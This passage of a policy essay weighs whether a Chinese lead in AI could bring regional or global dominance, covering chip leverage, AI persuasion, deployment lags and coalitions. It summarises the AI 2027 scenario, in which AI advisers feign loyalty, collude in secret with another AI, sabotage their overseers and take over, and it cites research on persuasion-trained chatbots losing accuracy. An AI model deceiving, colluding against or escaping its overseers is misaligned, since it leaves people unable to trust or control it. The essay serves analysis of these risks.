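As with rare earths, using the threat would drive customers to other suppliers, but switching takes time. Britain decided in 2020 to remove Huawei's equipment from its 5G networks and gave operators until the end of 2027 to finish. Beijing would have leverage over a country that depended on Chinese suppliers for seven years while it switched. CNAS wants Washington to offer alternatives and to avoid unnecessary limits on other countries' choices.

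American pressure already affects these sales. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system built on 3,000 Ascend chips, and her office withdrew the announcement a day later. Malaysia could hesitate because it had other suppliers. If a decisive lead made Chinese AI much better as well as cheaper, fewer countries would be able to refuse it. Poorer neighbours with little money for a second supplier would become dependent first, and the United States, which has its own chips and models, would be among the last.

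### Persuasion and a "virtual Bismarck"

Amodei thinks future AI could essentially brainwash many or even most people. He is less worried about a feed such as TikTok's than about a personal AI assistant that learns about someone over years and gradually shapes all their opinions. Beijing could control a foreign country this way only if that country's citizens used a Chinese-controlled assistant, the assistant changed their political views, and those views changed what their government did.

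A 2025 study in *Science* by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues provides evidence for the second step. Almost 77,000 British adults discussed political questions with chatbots. Training the models to persuade made them considerably more effective but less accurate. Tailoring arguments to the individual added little, which counts somewhat against Amodei's picture. However, the study tested short conversations, and Amodei is worried about relationships that last for years.

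Access is a much harder problem for Beijing. A government can ban an AI assistant, as Taiwan banned its agencies from using DeepSeek in early 2025. This method still probably has its best chance in Taiwan, because people there read Chinese and one side of the island's politics already favours closer ties with the mainland. If enough Taiwanese voters came to see resistance as hopeless, Beijing could get a settlement without an invasion. To achieve global dominance this way, it would have to make the same methods work in dozens of languages and get past many suspicious governments.

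Amodei also imagines AI as an adviser to rulers, a "virtual Bismarck". Otto von Bismarck unified Germany through three short wars between 1864 and 1871, then stopped expanding, largely because he feared the other powers would unite against him. After he lost office in 1890, France and Russia formed an alliance. An excellent strategist might therefore advise Xi to make what gains he could in Asia and avoid alarming anyone else.

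A ruler would also have to be sure that his AI adviser was on his side. In AI 2027's scenario, AI advisers to the American and Chinese delegations end up steering the talks at a summit. The Chinese system has convinced the Party that it is loyal, but it plans to betray the Party.

### How long the advantage would last

Once other countries have comparable AI, they can also build drones, defend networks and train persuasive models. How long China keeps its advantage therefore depends on both the length of its lead and the time each side needs to put its models to use. If China leads by *L* months and needs *C* months to turn a new model into working weapons, while its rival needs *R* months, China has those weapons to itself for *L* + *R* − *C* months.

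If both sides need only a few weeks, a 12-month lead gives China about 12 months of advantage. If China needs three years and the United States two and a half, the advantage shrinks to six months. If China still needs three years but the United States needs only two, China has no advantage. Six months could be long enough to take Taiwan, but it seems too short to subdue the other major powers unless China used the time to stop them from catching up.

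Anthropic expects a government to be able to field a new military capability within weeks. In ChinAI, Ding points out that Anthropic's evidence is a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where armies already fighting with drones keep improving them. He has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armed forces, and its main effects were on communications, transport and logistics, not on spectacular new weapons.

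Amodei argued in January 2025 that even if China's AI were only equal to America's, China could put more talent, money and attention into military uses and take a commanding lead in everything. Ding thinks the opposite is more likely. He describes a Chinese "diffusion deficit", citing Chinese businesses' low use of cloud computing. He also believes the American military probably leads the world in using private companies to adopt the cloud. If he is right, *C* is larger than *R*, and a Chinese lead would be worth less than an American lead of the same length.

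But unlike electric motors, which could not redesign the factories that used them, powerful AI could rewrite an army's software, test it in simulations and train the people who operate it. Ding responds by citing an experiment at OpenAI in which three engineers built a product without writing any code themselves. They had to reorganise their work around supervising the AI and for a time spent every Friday fixing its mistakes. An army would find such changes much harder. But this was an early attempt, and later models may correct their own mistakes.

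How quickly a lead in AI turns into power probably depends on the task. The Firefox team got results from Mythos within weeks because finding and fixing flaws is almost entirely software work. A drone force takes longer because it needs factories, trained units and commanders who have practised with it. A Chinese lead would therefore produce an advantage in cyberattacks first and in conquest much later, by which time rivals might have caught up. CSET's *National Power After AI* also suggests that authoritarian states may gain from AI that needs a lot of data, because they already collect so much about their own people. Those gains help a state control its own population more than they help it exert power abroad.

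### Whether others would unite

Other states would also react to a Chinese lead. CNAS advises Washington to prepare to copy or steal AGI if China gets it first, and to rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing it. AI 2027 predicts that a race to superintelligence will end in war, a deal or "effective surrender" by the weaker side. The United States and its allies produce more than half of the world's output, so together they would have the means to resist.

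History gives less reason to expect that they would act together. In *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe* (2005), Victoria Tin-bor Hui describes how the state of Qin conquered its six main rivals by 221 BC, partly by bribing and dividing them. In a 2007 study of several ancient and medieval systems of states, William Wohlforth and colleagues found that coalitions often failed to stop one power from dominating. A country with the best AI could offer each government cheap medicines, weapons or economic growth in return for staying out of a coalition against it.

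But Qin's rivals were its neighbours, and none could destroy its capital from far away. Together, nuclear weapons and distance would give a modern coalition much more time to form. A coalition to protect Taiwan is more likely to fail, since many countries could decide that the island was not worth a war.

### Where the scenarios end

In Anthropic's adverse scenario, China falls well short of global dominance. It reaches near-parity and gains influence over some markets, but the United States and many other countries can still refuse its demands.

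AI 2027 goes much further, and neither of its two endings puts the Party in charge. In one, a misaligned American AI kills everyone. In the other, the Chinese AI bargains with a stronger American one without its Chinese overseers' knowledge. The two AIs design a third to enforce their deal, which gives the American side most of the resources in space. Around 2030 the Chinese AI sabotages the Party's attempt to suppress protests, and a drone-assisted coup overthrows the Party. A world government follows under "obvious U.S. control".

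AI 2027 describes American dominance made possible by a fivefold advantage in compute. If the countries' positions were reversed, similar steps could lead to a world government under the Party. China would need the larger share of compute and an AI that really obeyed it, but in the scenario it has neither.

In other scenarios, governments share power. One of the eight scenarios in RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) is a second Cold War, in which decentralised development of AGI strengthens America's rivals, especially China. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a later scenario by Kokotajlo's team, in which Washington and Beijing agree on a slowdown that each can verify. Superintelligence then arrives only in 2040, and its power is spread widely.

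### One cause or many obstacles

The estimated chance of Chinese dominance depends on how the steps toward it are related. Suppose, for illustration, that after China gains the lead, regional dominance takes three steps and global dominance takes five, and that each step has a 50 per cent chance of happening.

If the steps are independent, their chances of success multiply. But the steps could share a cause, such as how powerful AI turns out to be. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that AI is overwhelmingly powerful. Each step has a 90 per cent chance of success if it is, and a 10 per cent chance if it isn't. Each step then has a 50 per cent chance overall, but success at one makes success at the next more likely.

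| How the steps are related | Regional dominance (three steps) | Global dominance (five steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| Shared cause | 36.5% | 29.5% |

Regional dominance is four times as likely as global dominance if the steps are independent, but only slightly more likely with the shared cause. This helps explain why Amodei's argument moves so readily from a Chinese lead to a worldwide dictatorship, while Ding sees a long series of separate difficulties. Amodei thinks that AI able to win a war over Taiwan might also find the submarines, outwit the coalition and run the factories.

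Some of the obstacles clearly don't share that cause. More intelligent models don't change the width of the Pacific or the number of other nuclear-armed states. Better AI could help China overcome both, but China would still have to build the ships, sensors and missiles to do it.
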